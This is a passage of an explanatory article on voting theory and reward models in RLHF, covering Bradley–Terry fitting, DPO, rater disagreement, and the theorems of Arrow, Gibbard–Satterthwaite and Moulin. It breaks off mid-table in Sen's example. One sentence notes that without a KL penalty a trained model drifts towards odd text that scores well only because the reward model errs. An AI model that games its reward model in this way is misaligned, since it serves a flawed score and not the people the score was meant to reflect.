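# Voting theory and the aggregation of rater preferences in reward models

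## How raters' comparisons become one reward model

A reward model is a function that takes a prompt and a language model's response to it and returns one number, meant to measure how good the response is. Developers fit this function to the choices of raters, people who compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. They then train the language model to write responses that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Voting theory, or social choice theory, is the mathematical study of how a group with differing preferences can arrive at one ranking or decision. It is relevant to reward models because a reward model gives each response a single number, no matter how many raters supplied the comparisons or how much they disagreed.

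The standard recipe dates from 2022, when OpenAI used it to make InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows a model's initial training on text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook last updated in November 2026, places it between imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. RLHF is used mainly for style and other qualities that can't be checked mechanically. Reward models are still used in this stage. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe from September 2026, includes reinforcement learning against a ready-made reward model.

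### From choices to scores

A developer collects prompts and has the language model write several responses to each. For InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022) hired about 40 contractors to rank four to nine responses at a time. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons, so the 33,000 prompts in their reward-model data yielded far more than 33,000 comparisons. For other datasets, raters see just two responses and say which is better, and often by how much.

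Turning comparisons into scores takes an assumption about how scores give rise to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ and $y'$ are two responses, $r(x,y)$ is the reward of response $y$, and the left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is one point higher has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is two points higher has an 88% chance. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged. Economists know this model as a binary logit,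 as Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*.

The reward model is usually itself a language model, with a new final layer that outputs one number in place of the layer that predicts the next word. Write $\theta$ for its adjustable parameters. Training looks for the $\theta$ under which the raters' actual choices were most probable, which amounts to minimising this loss:

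$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^+) - r_\theta(x,y^-)\big)$$

The sum is over all comparisons in the data, where $y^+$ is the response the rater chose and $y^-$ is the one the rater rejected. A comparison adds about 0.69 to the loss when the two scores are equal and almost nothing when the chosen response scores much higher. When the chosen response scores lower, the comparison adds more to the loss as the gap widens.

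Suppose ten raters compare responses A and B, and seven pick A. The loss is lowest when $\sigma$ of the score gap equals 0.7, which happens at a gap of $\ln(7/3)$, or about 0.85. With two responses, the gap encodes the vote share. With nine responses, there are 36 vote shares but only nine scores, and in general no set of scores reproduces all the shares, so the fit is a compromise among them.

The function $r$ takes only a prompt and a response, not the rater's identity, so comparisons from two people who always want opposite things contribute to the same sum. Many developers also discard the vote share. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) note in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that typical datasets collapse several raters' votes on a pair into one majority label before training starts, so a 7–3 split and a 10–0 split produce the same label.

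### From scores to a trained language model

The last stage adjusts the language model so that its responses earn high rewards, while a penalty holds it near its starting point:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The policy $\pi$ is the language model, treated as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same model before this stage. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over prompts and, in the first term, over the policy's responses. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. The positive number $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty (some papers write $\beta$ for its reciprocal). Without the penalty, the language model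 drifts towards odd text that scores well only because the reward model is wrong about it.

If training reached the exact optimum, the new policy would be

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

For the ten raters, the score gap of 0.85 multiplies the odds of A over B by $(7/3)^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 1$ that factor is 7/3, which matches the vote. At $\beta = 0.1$ it is about 4,800, so a language model that started out equally likely to write either response would almost never write B. In their survey of the field, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn that an aggregation error that looks minor in the scores can become a large one in the trained model's behaviour.

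Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model. It solves the formula for the optimal policy backwards, for the reward: $r(x,y)$ equals $\beta \log\big(\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Since Bradley–Terry uses only differences between responses to the same prompt, the extra term cancels. What remains is the same logistic loss with the language model's own probabilities in place of the scores:

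$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the language model. Lambert reports that DPO tends to perform slightly worse than reinforcement learning in comparisons, but that developers use it widely because it is simple. DPO does not avoid the problem of disagreeing raters. As Rawat points out, it replaces the explicit reward with an implicit one and does not address whose preferences count.

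### Two readings of a split vote

On one reading, a 7–3 split in favor of A means that A is better and three raters misjudged it. On this view, every response has a true quality that raters perceive with varying accuracy, and the logistic curve describes their errors, which become more frequent as two responses get closer in quality. Fitting a reward model then means estimating that quality, and more raters make the estimate more accurate. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) observes that RLHF methods assume a true reward function of this kind. Data collection often follows the same logic. For example, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a large public dataset, keeps the three judgments that agreed most with each other out of the three to five collected for each pair.

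On the other reading, seven people want A, three want B, and nobody has made a mistake. All ten might give the same answers if asked again. There is then no true score to recover, and anyone who fits one is combining conflicting preferences into a collective ranking, whether or not they think of it that way. Conitzer and colleagues call the result an opaque or flawed form of aggregation. Both readings produce the same data, seven votes against three, and Bradley–Terry training returns a score gap of 0.85 in either case, so choosing between them requires other evidence.

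Raters often disagree. The InstructGPT raters agreed 72.6% of the time. In the datasets that Halpern and colleagues used in 2025, the average share of raters who sided with the majority on a pair was 84% for summaries of Reddit posts, 74% for HelpSteer2 and 63% for MultiPref. These shares need careful reading because small panels can produce majorities by chance. Four raters tossing coins would average 69%, which is higher than the MultiPref figure, so ties probably pull that figure down. The Reddit summaries had seven or eight raters per pair, and their 84% is well above the 65% or so expected from coin-tossing. *TaP* (2025) found agreement close to 80% on 300 pairs, though its three raters were all doctoral students with an interest in computer science.

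Some of this is plainly noise. In the study behind *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters came back after three days to repeat their own judgments with the earlier answers hidden, and preferred the same response in only 68% of 75 comparisons. That is a small sample from one kind of task, but people who contradict themselves a third of the time will contradict each other too. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looked at scores that the same rater gave to similar prompts in two datasets and found that inconsistency was routine for the typical rater, not the vice of a careless few. (Similar prompts are not identical ones, so part of that may be reasonable discrimination.)

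The most direct evidence for the other reading comes from a study of why raters disagreed. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that raters diverged on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, excluding pairs where every rater chose a tie or had only a slight preference. They then sorted samples of the diverging pairs by cause, allowing several causes per pair. Response length contributed to 38% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while errors in a response contributed to 14% and 24%. The causes are the researchers' own interpretations, and those who labelled the same pairs agreed only moderately. Still, most of the causes they found look like differences in taste or sensible but different readings of a vague prompt. The reward models they tested favoured one response about as firmly when raters diverged as when raters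 agreed.

Differences between groups of raters are harder to interpret. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, reanalysed MultiPref, in which two crowdworkers and two subject experts judged every pair. The two experts gave different answers 50.1% of the time, apparently with ties counted as answers. On the 2,885 pairs where each group agreed internally, the two groups preferred opposite responses 9.2% of the time. The groups may have different standards, but four interchangeable raters who each picked the better response 82% of the time would produce about as many reversals by chance, ignoring ties.

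Disagreement between raters is therefore partly noise and partly real difference in preference, and no one has a clean estimate of the proportions. The distinction matters because only noise averages out. A larger panel will rightly outvote a rater who picked the wrong answer while distracted. But someone who likes short answers will still like them next week, and hiring a thousand more raters only gives a more precise estimate of how many people share that preference.

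### The raters as voters

To the extent that raters want different things, they are voters and the responses are candidates. A **preference profile** is the list of the raters' rankings of the responses. A **voting rule** is any procedure that takes a profile and returns a group ranking or a winner. A **majority** prefers one response to another when more than half the raters rank it higher. A **Condorcet winner** is a response that a majority prefers when it is compared against each of the others. There may not be one, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which is called a **Condorcet cycle**. The **Borda count** scores each response by how often raters prefer it to the others, averaged over raters and opponents. With three responses, this gives the same order as awarding two points for first place, one for second and none for third. Under ideal conditions, Bradley–Terry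 training also ranks the responses in Borda order.

Reasonable rules can part ways on the same profile. Conitzer and colleagues give one with 23 voters:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

C wins on Borda points with 25, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, the candidate with the fewest first places, and a recount then elects A over B by 12 votes to 11. The pairwise majorities form a cycle, which the ranked pairs rule breaks by ignoring the narrowest majority, A's win over B, so B wins. The three rules thus elect three different winners from the same ballots, and classical theorems on voting show that no method avoids all such problems.

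A smaller profile also raises the question for reward models. One MultiPref prompt is about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. Zhang and colleagues use it to illustrate disagreement over length, where one response had 356 words and the other had 53. Suppose the language model had also written an answer of medium length, and five raters had ranked all three.

| Raters | First | Second | Third |
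|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | medium | short | long |
| 3 | long | medium | short |

Developers sometimes settle such matters themselves, regardless of what the raters prefer. For example, the *Rufus-Air* recipe applies a length penalty alongside its reward model. But suppose the scores depend only on these five people. Three of them rank the long answer first and two rank it last, while nobody ranks the medium answer last. Which of the three answers should the reward model favour?

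## The classical theorems on voting, 1781 to 1980

Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet, the two Frenchmen who founded the mathematics of voting, would have disagreed about the necklace answers. Borda would have chosen the medium one and Condorcet the long one. They differed over whether a voter's opinion of a third option should affect the choice between two others, and later theorists kept returning to that question.

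### Borda, Condorcet and the cycle

Borda, in his *Mémoire sur les Élections au Scrutin* in the French Academy of Sciences' volume for 1781, attacked the common belief that the candidate with the most votes is the one the voters want. In his example, eight of 21 voters put A first, seven put B first and six put C first. A wins if they vote only for their first choice, although the other 13 voters all rank A last. Borda proposed giving candidates points according to their place in each voter's ranking. Seven of A's supporters rank C second and one ranks B second, while the supporters of B and C put each other's candidate second. With two points for first place and one for second, C gets 26 points, B gets 21 and A gets 16. He knew that one could instead hold a separate election between every two candidates and add up each candidate's votes, but with many candidates this would take too many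 elections.

In the necklace rankings, medium gets two votes against long and all five against short, a total of seven. Long gets three votes against each of the others, a total of six. Medium therefore wins the Borda count.

Condorcet held, in an essay of 1785, that the option now called the Condorcet winner should be elected whenever there is one. Here the Condorcet winner is long, which beats both medium and short by three votes to two. On this view, the five votes for medium over short are no evidence about whether medium is better than long. A defender of Borda can reply that the two voters who favour medium may care more, since they rank long last, below even short, while the three who favour long rank medium just below it. But this is a guess, because a ranking doesn't record how much anyone cares, and the gap between two options on a ballot depends on which other options are on it.

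Condorcet's principle has a difficulty of its own, which he discovered himself: there may be a cycle instead of a winner. Three voters are enough to produce one:

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The Borda count gives a three-way tie. Barnett notes in *The French Connection* that scholars essentially forgot both men's work until the twentieth century.

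### Black's median voter theorem

In 1948 the Scottish economist Duncan Black described a large class of cases in which majorities never cycle. Suppose the options lie on a line, like levels of public spending. A voter's preferences are **single-peaked** if the voter has a favourite point, the peak, and, of any two options on the same side of the peak, prefers the one closer to it. The voter may rank two options on opposite sides in either order.

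*Black's theorem.* If an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences on the same line, the median peak beats every other option in a pairwise majority vote.

*Proof.* Let $m$ be the median peak and $x$ any option to its left. The median voter prefers $m$ to $x$. So does every voter whose peak lies further right, because $m$ lies between $x$ and that peak. With $n$ voters, that makes at least $(n+1)/2$ people, a majority. The same argument works in mirror image for options to the right. ∎

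If no voter is indifferent between two options, the theorem also rules out cycles. Voters' preferences over any three of the options are still single-peaked, so one of the three beats the other two, and the three can't form a cycle. Any longer cycle of majorities would contain a cycle of three, so longer cycles are also impossible.

On the line from short to long, the peaks in the necklace example are medium, medium, long, long, long. The median peak is long, so Black's theorem gives Condorcet's choice. This median is at one end of the line, which shows that a median is not always a compromise. The three voters in Condorcet's cycle do not all have single-peaked preferences on any one line. A single-peaked voter can't rank the middle option last, but each of A, B and C is some voter's last choice, so none of them can be in the middle.

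The theorem needs an odd number of voters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the example of two voters who rank C, A, B and B, C, A, which are single-peaked on the line B, C, A. They split evenly on A against B and on B against C, but both prefer C to A, so the group has no consistent ranking. Adding one fixed ballot, the "phantom voter", fixes this.

Having the options on a line matters more than having an odd number of voters. For example, three voters might have to choose a point on a plane, representing a level of taxation and a level of military spending. Each voter prefers points closer to their own ideal, and the three ideal points form a triangle. If a proposed point lies off the straight line through two of the ideal points, moving it directly towards that line brings it closer to both, so those two voters outvote the third. An unbeatable point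 would have to lie on all three lines through pairs of ideal points, which is impossible because the three lines have no point in common.

Adding voters seldom produces a Condorcet winner. Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, describes a condition that Charles Plott found in 1967. Suppose an odd number of voters each prefer options closer to their own ideal point, and no two ideal points are the same. A Condorcet winner then exists only if it is one voter's ideal point and the other voters' ideal points can be paired so that the two in each pair lie in exactly opposite directions from it. A small change in one voter's views can break this symmetry. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that when there is no Condorcet winner, majority preferences can generally be expected to cycle through virtually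 the whole space. Whoever sets the agenda can then use a series of majority votes to move the group from almost any point to almost any other, even one that every voter likes less than some alternative.

Miller thinks political scientists have made too much of this chaos. Let $r$ be the radius of the smallest circle that touches every line with no more than half of the ideal points on either side. A single majority vote can move the outcome at most $2r$ further from the circle's centre. When the circle is small, reaching a remote point takes many votes, and the proposals have to jump back and forth across the space.

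Raising the voting threshold can also guarantee that some alternative is unbeaten. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, found conditions on voters' preferences under which no alternative can win 64% of the vote against the mean voter's favourite. The triangle fails those conditions because each alternative loses to another by two votes to one, or 67%.

### Arrow's theorem

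Borda, Condorcet and Black each examined particular rules. The American economist Kenneth Arrow instead wrote down what a rule should do and asked which rules do it. His rules take a preference profile and return a group ranking, with ties allowed in both. In their modern form, his conditions are these:

- Any profile allowed: the rule works for every combination of individual rankings.
- Transitive output: the result is always a ranking, never a cycle.
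- Unanimity: if every voter prefers $x$ to $y$, so does the group.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if each voter orders $x$ and $y$ the same way in two profiles, so does the group.
- No dictator: there is no voter whose every strict preference becomes the group's preference, whatever the other voters think.

*Arrow's theorem (1951).* With three or more options and a finite number of voters, no rule meets all five conditions.

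For any four of the five conditions, some rule meets them all. Majority voting fails only transitivity, because it can produce cycles, and it meets that condition too if only single-peaked profiles can arise and the number of voters is odd. The Borda count fails only independence, a fixed ranking that ignores the voters fails only unanimity, and a dictatorship fails only the last condition.

Independence is the hardest condition to grasp. Suppose one voter ranks four options A, B, C, D and two voters rank them B, A, C, D. Under the Borda count, with four points for first place down to one for last, B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the first voter moves B to the bottom, A beats B by 10 to 9, even though nobody has changed their order of A and B. The Borda count thus lets a voter's view of C and D affect the contest between A and B. The condition compares two profiles over the same set of options.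 People often misread it as being about adding or removing an option, and Arrow encouraged this by illustrating it with a candidate who dies after the vote.

*Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Geanakoplos, 2005) gives a four-step proof that assumes every condition except non-dictatorship and shows that some voter must be a dictator.

1. Pick an option $b$, and suppose every voter ranks $b$ either first or last. Then the group also ranks $b$ first or last. If it didn't, there would be options $a$ and $c$ with $a$ at least as high as $b$, and $b$ at least as high as $c$. Let every voter move $c$ above $a$. Because $b$ sits at one end of every ballot, this needn't change anyone's order of $a$ and $b$ or of $b$ and $c$. By independence the group still puts $a$ at least level with $b$ and $b$ at least level with $c$, so it puts $a$ at least level with $c$. But everyone now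 prefers $c$ to $a$, which contradicts unanimity.

2. Start with $b$ last on every ballot, so that the group ranks it last. Let the voters move $b$ to first place one at a time. At the end the group must rank it first. By step 1 it can never be in between, so there is one voter whose move takes $b$ from the bottom of the group's ranking to the top. This is the pivotal voter.

3. The pivotal voter dictates the group's order of any two options $a$ and $c$ other than $b$. Let this voter rank $a$ above $b$ above $c$. Voters who have already moved keep $b$ first, the rest keep it last, and all of them order $a$ and $c$ however they like. Every voter's order of $a$ and $b$ is as it was just before the pivotal move, so the group puts $a$ above $b$. Every voter's order of $b$ and $c$ is as it was just after, so the group puts $b$ above $c$. Hence the group puts $a$ above $c$, whatever the other voters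 think of those two.

4. Repeating the argument with $c$ in place of $b$ yields a voter who dictates the order of $a$ and $b$. The pivotal voter from step 2 changed the group's order of $a$ and $b$ single-handed, which would be impossible if somebody else dictated it. So they are the same person, who dictates every pair. ∎

The proof relies mostly on independence, which lets it rearrange ballots without affecting the comparison at hand. Independence is also the condition with the weakest defence, though unanimity has critics too. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that unanimity can clash with individual rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that surprisingly little has been written to justify independence, and reports an objection from the political scientist Gerry Mackie. In the American presidential election of 2000, independence would exclude voters' opinions of Abraham Lincoln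 from the group's ranking of Bush and Gore, which seems right, but it would also exclude their opinions of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot. The best argument for independence may come from strategic voting, which Arrow left aside. A voter can exploit a rule that violates independence, as the voter who moved B to the bottom could have done.

### Why utilities help only if people share a scale

Arrow worked with rankings because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's theorem still holds when people rate how much they like each option, if those ratings cannot be compared between people.

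Suppose Ann's utilities are 3 for A and 1 for B, and Bob's are 0 for A and 1 for B. A has the higher total, 3 against 2. But if there is no common scale, 0 and 10 describe Bob's preferences equally well, and B then wins 11 to 3. A rule that doesn't assume a common scale must return the same group ranking whenever anyone replaces their utility function $u_i$ with $a_i u_i + b_i$, for any $a_i > 0$ and any $b_i$.

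Now add independence, in the form that the group's order of $x$ and $y$ depends only on people's utilities for those two. Take two utility profiles, $u$ and $v$, in which each person orders $x$ and $y$ the same way. For each person with a strict preference, set

$$a_i = \frac{v_i(x)-v_i(y)}{u_i(x)-u_i(y)}, \qquad b_i = v_i(x) - a_i u_i(x).$$

The number $a_i$ is positive because person $i$ orders $x$ and $y$ the same way in both profiles. (If person $i$ is indifferent between the two, we set $a_i = 1$.) This rescaling turns each person's utilities for $x$ and $y$ in profile $u$ into those in profile $v$, so the group must order $x$ and $y$ the same way in both. The group's ordering of $x$ and $y$ therefore depends only on how each person orders them, and Arrow's theorem applies as before.

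The argument fails if utilities share a common unit, because we can't stretch Ann's scale without stretching Bob's by the same factor. Adding up utilities then meets all of Arrow's conditions in their utility form. The sums for $x$ and $y$ do not depend on any third option, sums always give a ranking, and no single person dictates the result. If levels of welfare are comparable between people, we can instead rank options by the welfare of the worst-off person, in the spirit of John Rawls.

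Rescaling each person's utilities so that their favourite option gets 1 and their least favourite gets 0 makes the numbers easy to add, but independence fails because a person's number for $x$ now depends on which options are best and worst for them. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki observed in 2007 that ranking options by their median grade, on a scale with grades such as "good" and "poor", satisfies a version of Arrow's conditions, but they insisted that voters share a common language of grades. If one person's "good" may be another's "acceptable", grades contain no more usable information than rankings, and a close variant of Arrow's theorem applies.

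### Strategic voting

Everything so far assumes that ballots are sincere. The voter who moved B to the bottom may have done so only to get A elected, while still thinking B was second best. Borda reportedly answered this complaint by saying he meant his scheme for honest people. A rule is **strategyproof** if no voter, in any profile, can get an outcome they prefer by misreporting their preferences.

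The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that almost no rule has this property.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem (1973, 1975) applies to rules that select a single winner from ranked ballots without using chance, where at least three options can win. Any such rule that is strategyproof is a dictatorship, meaning that one voter always gets their favourite among the possible winners.

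The result depends on both assumptions about the rule. With only two options, majority voting is strategyproof, since voting for the option one likes less can only help it win.

The theorem follows from Arrow's. Endriss (2019), in *Strategic Manipulation in Voting*, links the two through a property called monotonicity. A rule is monotonic if, whenever $x$ wins and one voter changes their ballot without moving any option from below $x$ to above it, $x$ still wins. If, for simplicity, ballots contain no ties and every option can win, then every strategyproof rule is monotonic. To see why, suppose the change made $y$ win instead. If the old ballot ranked $y$ above $x$, a voter who sincerely held that ranking would gain by submitting the new ballot. If the old ballot ranked $x$ above $y$, the new one does too, so a voter who sincerely held the new ranking would gain by submitting the old ballot.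 Either way, the rule is not strategyproof.

Monotonicity has two consequences. First, if every voter ranks $x$ first, $x$ wins, because a profile in which $x$ wins can be turned into this one by raising $x$ to the top of every ballot and rearranging the rest, and $x$ still wins. Second, if all voters rank the same two or three options above all others, one of those options wins. If some other option $z$ won, it would still win after every voter moved the same top option $y$ into first place, but then $y$ would be everyone's first choice and would have to win.

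Now use the rule to build a group ranking. To compare $x$ and $y$, move both to the top of every ballot, keep each voter's order between them, and place whichever one wins above the other. Rearranging the options below them can't change the winner, so this ranking satisfies independence, and it clearly satisfies unanimity. It has no cycles either. Given any three options, move all three to the top of every ballot. One of them wins, and it goes on winning if either of the others drops to third place, so it ranks above both. By Arrow's theorem, the ranking has a dictator. The rule's actual winner always heads this ranking, because moving it and a rival to the top of each ballot doesn't lift anything over it. The rule therefore always elects the dictator's favourite. ∎

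Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved more broadly that, apart from dictatorships and procedures with at most two outcomes, no procedure without chance guarantees every participant a strategy that is best whatever the others do. This holds whether voters give scores, spend tokens or take turns, so redesigning the ballot does not avoid the problem. But the theorem establishes only that some voter in some profile could gain from manipulation. It does not show how often such profiles arise, or whether the voter would know enough about the other ballots to take advantage.

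### Rules that use chance

Some lotteries are strategyproof. One picks a ballot at random and elects that ballot's first choice. Another picks two options at random and holds a majority vote between them. For the necklace rankings, the first lottery elects long with probability 3/5 and medium with probability 2/5, while the second elects long with probability 2/3 and medium with probability 1/3.

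Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, proved that few other kinds of rule are strategyproof. He considered rules that use ranked ballots without ties to assign each option a probability of being chosen. Such a rule is strategyproof if no voter can raise their expected utility by misreporting, for any utilities consistent with their true ranking.

Gibbard (1977) proved that every strategyproof rule of this kind is a lottery over strategyproof rules that each either depend on only one voter's ballot or allow only two fixed options to win.

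Gibbard proves the theorem by considering a voter who swaps two neighbouring options, $x$ and $y$, on a ballot. Under a strategyproof rule, the swap can only shift probability from the option that moved down to the one that moved up. Any other shift would let a voter with suitable utilities gain by misreporting. Gibbard then shows that the size of the shift is a sum of two terms, one depending only on the swapping voter's own ballot and the other only on how all the voters order $x$ and $y$. Collecting the terms splits the rule into a part for each voter and a part for each pair of options.

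Drawing a pair can elect an option that every voter ranks below some other option. This happens, for example, when everyone ranks A first but the draw produces B and C. With at least three options, a strategyproof rule that never elects such an option must be a random dictatorship, which picks a voter by lot, with fixed probabilities, and elects that voter's favourite.

Random dictatorship treats voters fairly if each has the same chance of being chosen, but it can't select a compromise that is nobody's favourite. Suppose two voters have opposite favourites, each worth 1 to its supporter and 0 to the other voter, and both value a third option at 0.9. Drawing a ballot at random gives each voter an expected utility of 0.5, though the third option would give both 0.9. Gibbard proved that a strategyproof rule can avoid all such waste only if the same voter always decides. He called his examples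 of strategyproof lotteries unattractive.

### Medians

Gibbard and Satterthwaite allowed voters to have any preferences. If preferences are single-peaked, there are good strategyproof rules, and the French economist Hervé Moulin described them completely.

*Moulin's theorem (1980).* Let $n$ voters with single-peaked preferences each report their peak. A rule selects the median of the $n$ reported peaks and some $n-1$ points fixed in advance if and only if it is strategyproof, treats all voters alike and never selects an option when everyone prefers another.

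Suppose five people share an office and want it at 18, 19, 20, 23 and 25 degrees. If two of the four fixed points are at the bottom of the thermostat's range and two are at the top, they cancel out, and the rule is Black's, which selects the median, 20. The person who wants 25 can't raise the result by asking for 30, and asking for less than 20 could only lower it. If the office used the average instead, the result would be 21, and the same person could raise it to 22 by asking for 30. The group can also use the fixed points to set a default. With all four at 21, the rule selects 21 unless all five people want it warmer or all five want it cooler.

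The same reasoning proves half of the theorem. If a voter's peak lies above the outcome, reporting any other peak above the outcome does not change it, and reporting one below can only move the outcome further from the voter's true peak. The same argument, with the directions reversed, applies to voters whose peaks lie below the outcome.

The converse is harder to prove, and Weymark (2011) gives a full proof in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*. One main idea is that, under a strategyproof rule based on peaks, voters whose peaks lie below the outcome could report the lowest possible point, and those whose peaks lie above it the highest, without changing the outcome. An outcome that is no voter's peak must therefore be one of the results the rule gives when everyone reports an extreme. Since the rule treats voters alike, those results depend only on how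 many voters report each extreme, and they serve as the fixed points. Weymark also shows that letting voters report their full preferences would add nothing, because an efficient strategyproof rule on this domain uses only the peaks.

In *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (1980), Moulin concluded that it makes little sense to object to median voting or one of its variants when the options lie on a line and preferences are single-peaked. He expected that extending this to two dimensions would be difficult.

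### The ways out

Relaxing the requirement that the group ranking be transitive achieves little. Gibbard showed that if only the group's strict preferences must be transitive, and Arrow's other conditions still hold, the result is an oligarchy, a set of voters who get their way when they agree and can each veto any strict group preference contrary to their own. Four other ways to avoid the impossibility theorems are more promising, though they don't all avoid the same ones.

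Restricting preferences deals with both Arrow's theorem and strategic voting. If everyone's preferences are single-peaked on one line, an odd number of voters can use majority voting, and choosing the median peak is strategyproof. But whether preferences have that shape is an empirical question, and the choice of voting rule can't change the answer. There is some evidence that discussion brings preferences closer to that shape, because people come to agree on what the issue is even when they still disagree about how to resolve it.

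Dropping independence allows the Borda count and many other rules that always produce a ranking. How two options rank against each other then depends on what voters think of the other options, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that voters will sometimes have reason to misreport those opinions.

Comparing utilities between people also avoids Arrow's impossibility result, and it lets two people's strong preferences outweigh three people's weak ones. But someone has to decide how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss, and rankings can't settle that. Strategic voting remains a problem because voters can exaggerate their utilities, and Gibbard's 1973 theorem covers reported utilities as well as rankings.

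If the group draws one ballot at random and enacts its first choice, voters have a reason to be honest, but the group will sometimes enact the favourite of a tiny minority. Other lotteries use more of the information on the ballots. A maximal lottery, for example, is one that no other lottery beats on average in majority comparisons. Maximal lotteries exist even when majority preferences cycle, but under Gibbard's 1977 theorem they can't be strategyproof.

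## What Arrow's theorem implies for a pool of raters, from 2023

Turning many people's rankings into one set of scores requires a rule for combining them, so Arrow's theorem applies. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, worked out this argument for RLHF. He assumed that the raters were a fair sample of the model's users, setting aside the common complaint that they aren't. He concluded that even then, no democratic procedure could align a model with everyone, and that a model trained on the raters' votes would always violate some user's private ethical preferences.

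### No perfect rule, but many usable ones

Mishra's example has three responses and three groups of raters:

| Share of raters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 45% | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 25% | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The majorities form a cycle: 55% prefer response 1 to response 2, 75% prefer 2 to 3, and 70% prefer 3 to 1. Counting first choices elects response 2, with 45%. A run-off eliminates response 3, whose supporters prefer 1 to 2, and so elects response 1. (These are the standard definitions, and Mishra labels his rules differently.)

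Mishra asks which voting rule is best, and takes Arrow's theorem to mean that no unique rule exists for training a model while treating all raters equally. But the theorem shows only that every rule breaks at least one of Arrow's conditions. It doesn't rule out good reasons for choosing one rule over another. Other lists of conditions do single out one rule. The mathematician H. Peyton Young proved in 1974 that only the Borda count meets a certain four conditions. One of them is that if two groups voting separately elect the same winner, they also elect it when they vote together.

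Even in Mishra's example, the case for response 2 is stronger than for response 1. Every response loses to another, but response 2 loses by only 10 percentage points, while response 1 loses by 40. Per 100 raters, response 2 gets 120 points under the Borda count, response 3 gets 95 and response 1 gets 85. Ranked pairs, which ignores the narrowest majority here, also elects response 2. A developer could still defend the run-off, but would have to explain why response 1 should win when 70% of raters prefer response 3.

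Mishra's practical worry depends only on the fact that different voting rules can give different results. Two companies could hire raters with identical opinions, combine their votes differently and release models that behave differently, and an outside auditor would not know why. He therefore proposes that developers state their voting rule in the model card, a document that describes a model and how its developer made it. He says it would be simpler for users if all developers adopted the same rule, but he leaves open how they would agree on one. Disclosure may be difficult because a developer who just minimises the Bradley–Terry loss may not realise that this amounts to a voting rule.

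### Sen's theorem and private preferences

Mishra bases his claim about private preferences on Sen's 1970 theorem that unanimity can clash with individual rights over personal matters, such as the colour of one's bedroom walls. Sen proved that no rule meets all three of these conditions: it works for any combination of preferences, it never selects an option when everyone prefers another, and it gives at least two people the final say over one pair of options each. A person has the final say over a pair if the rule never selects the option in it that they like less.

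His example has two characters, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, and would rather read it himself than have it go unread.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
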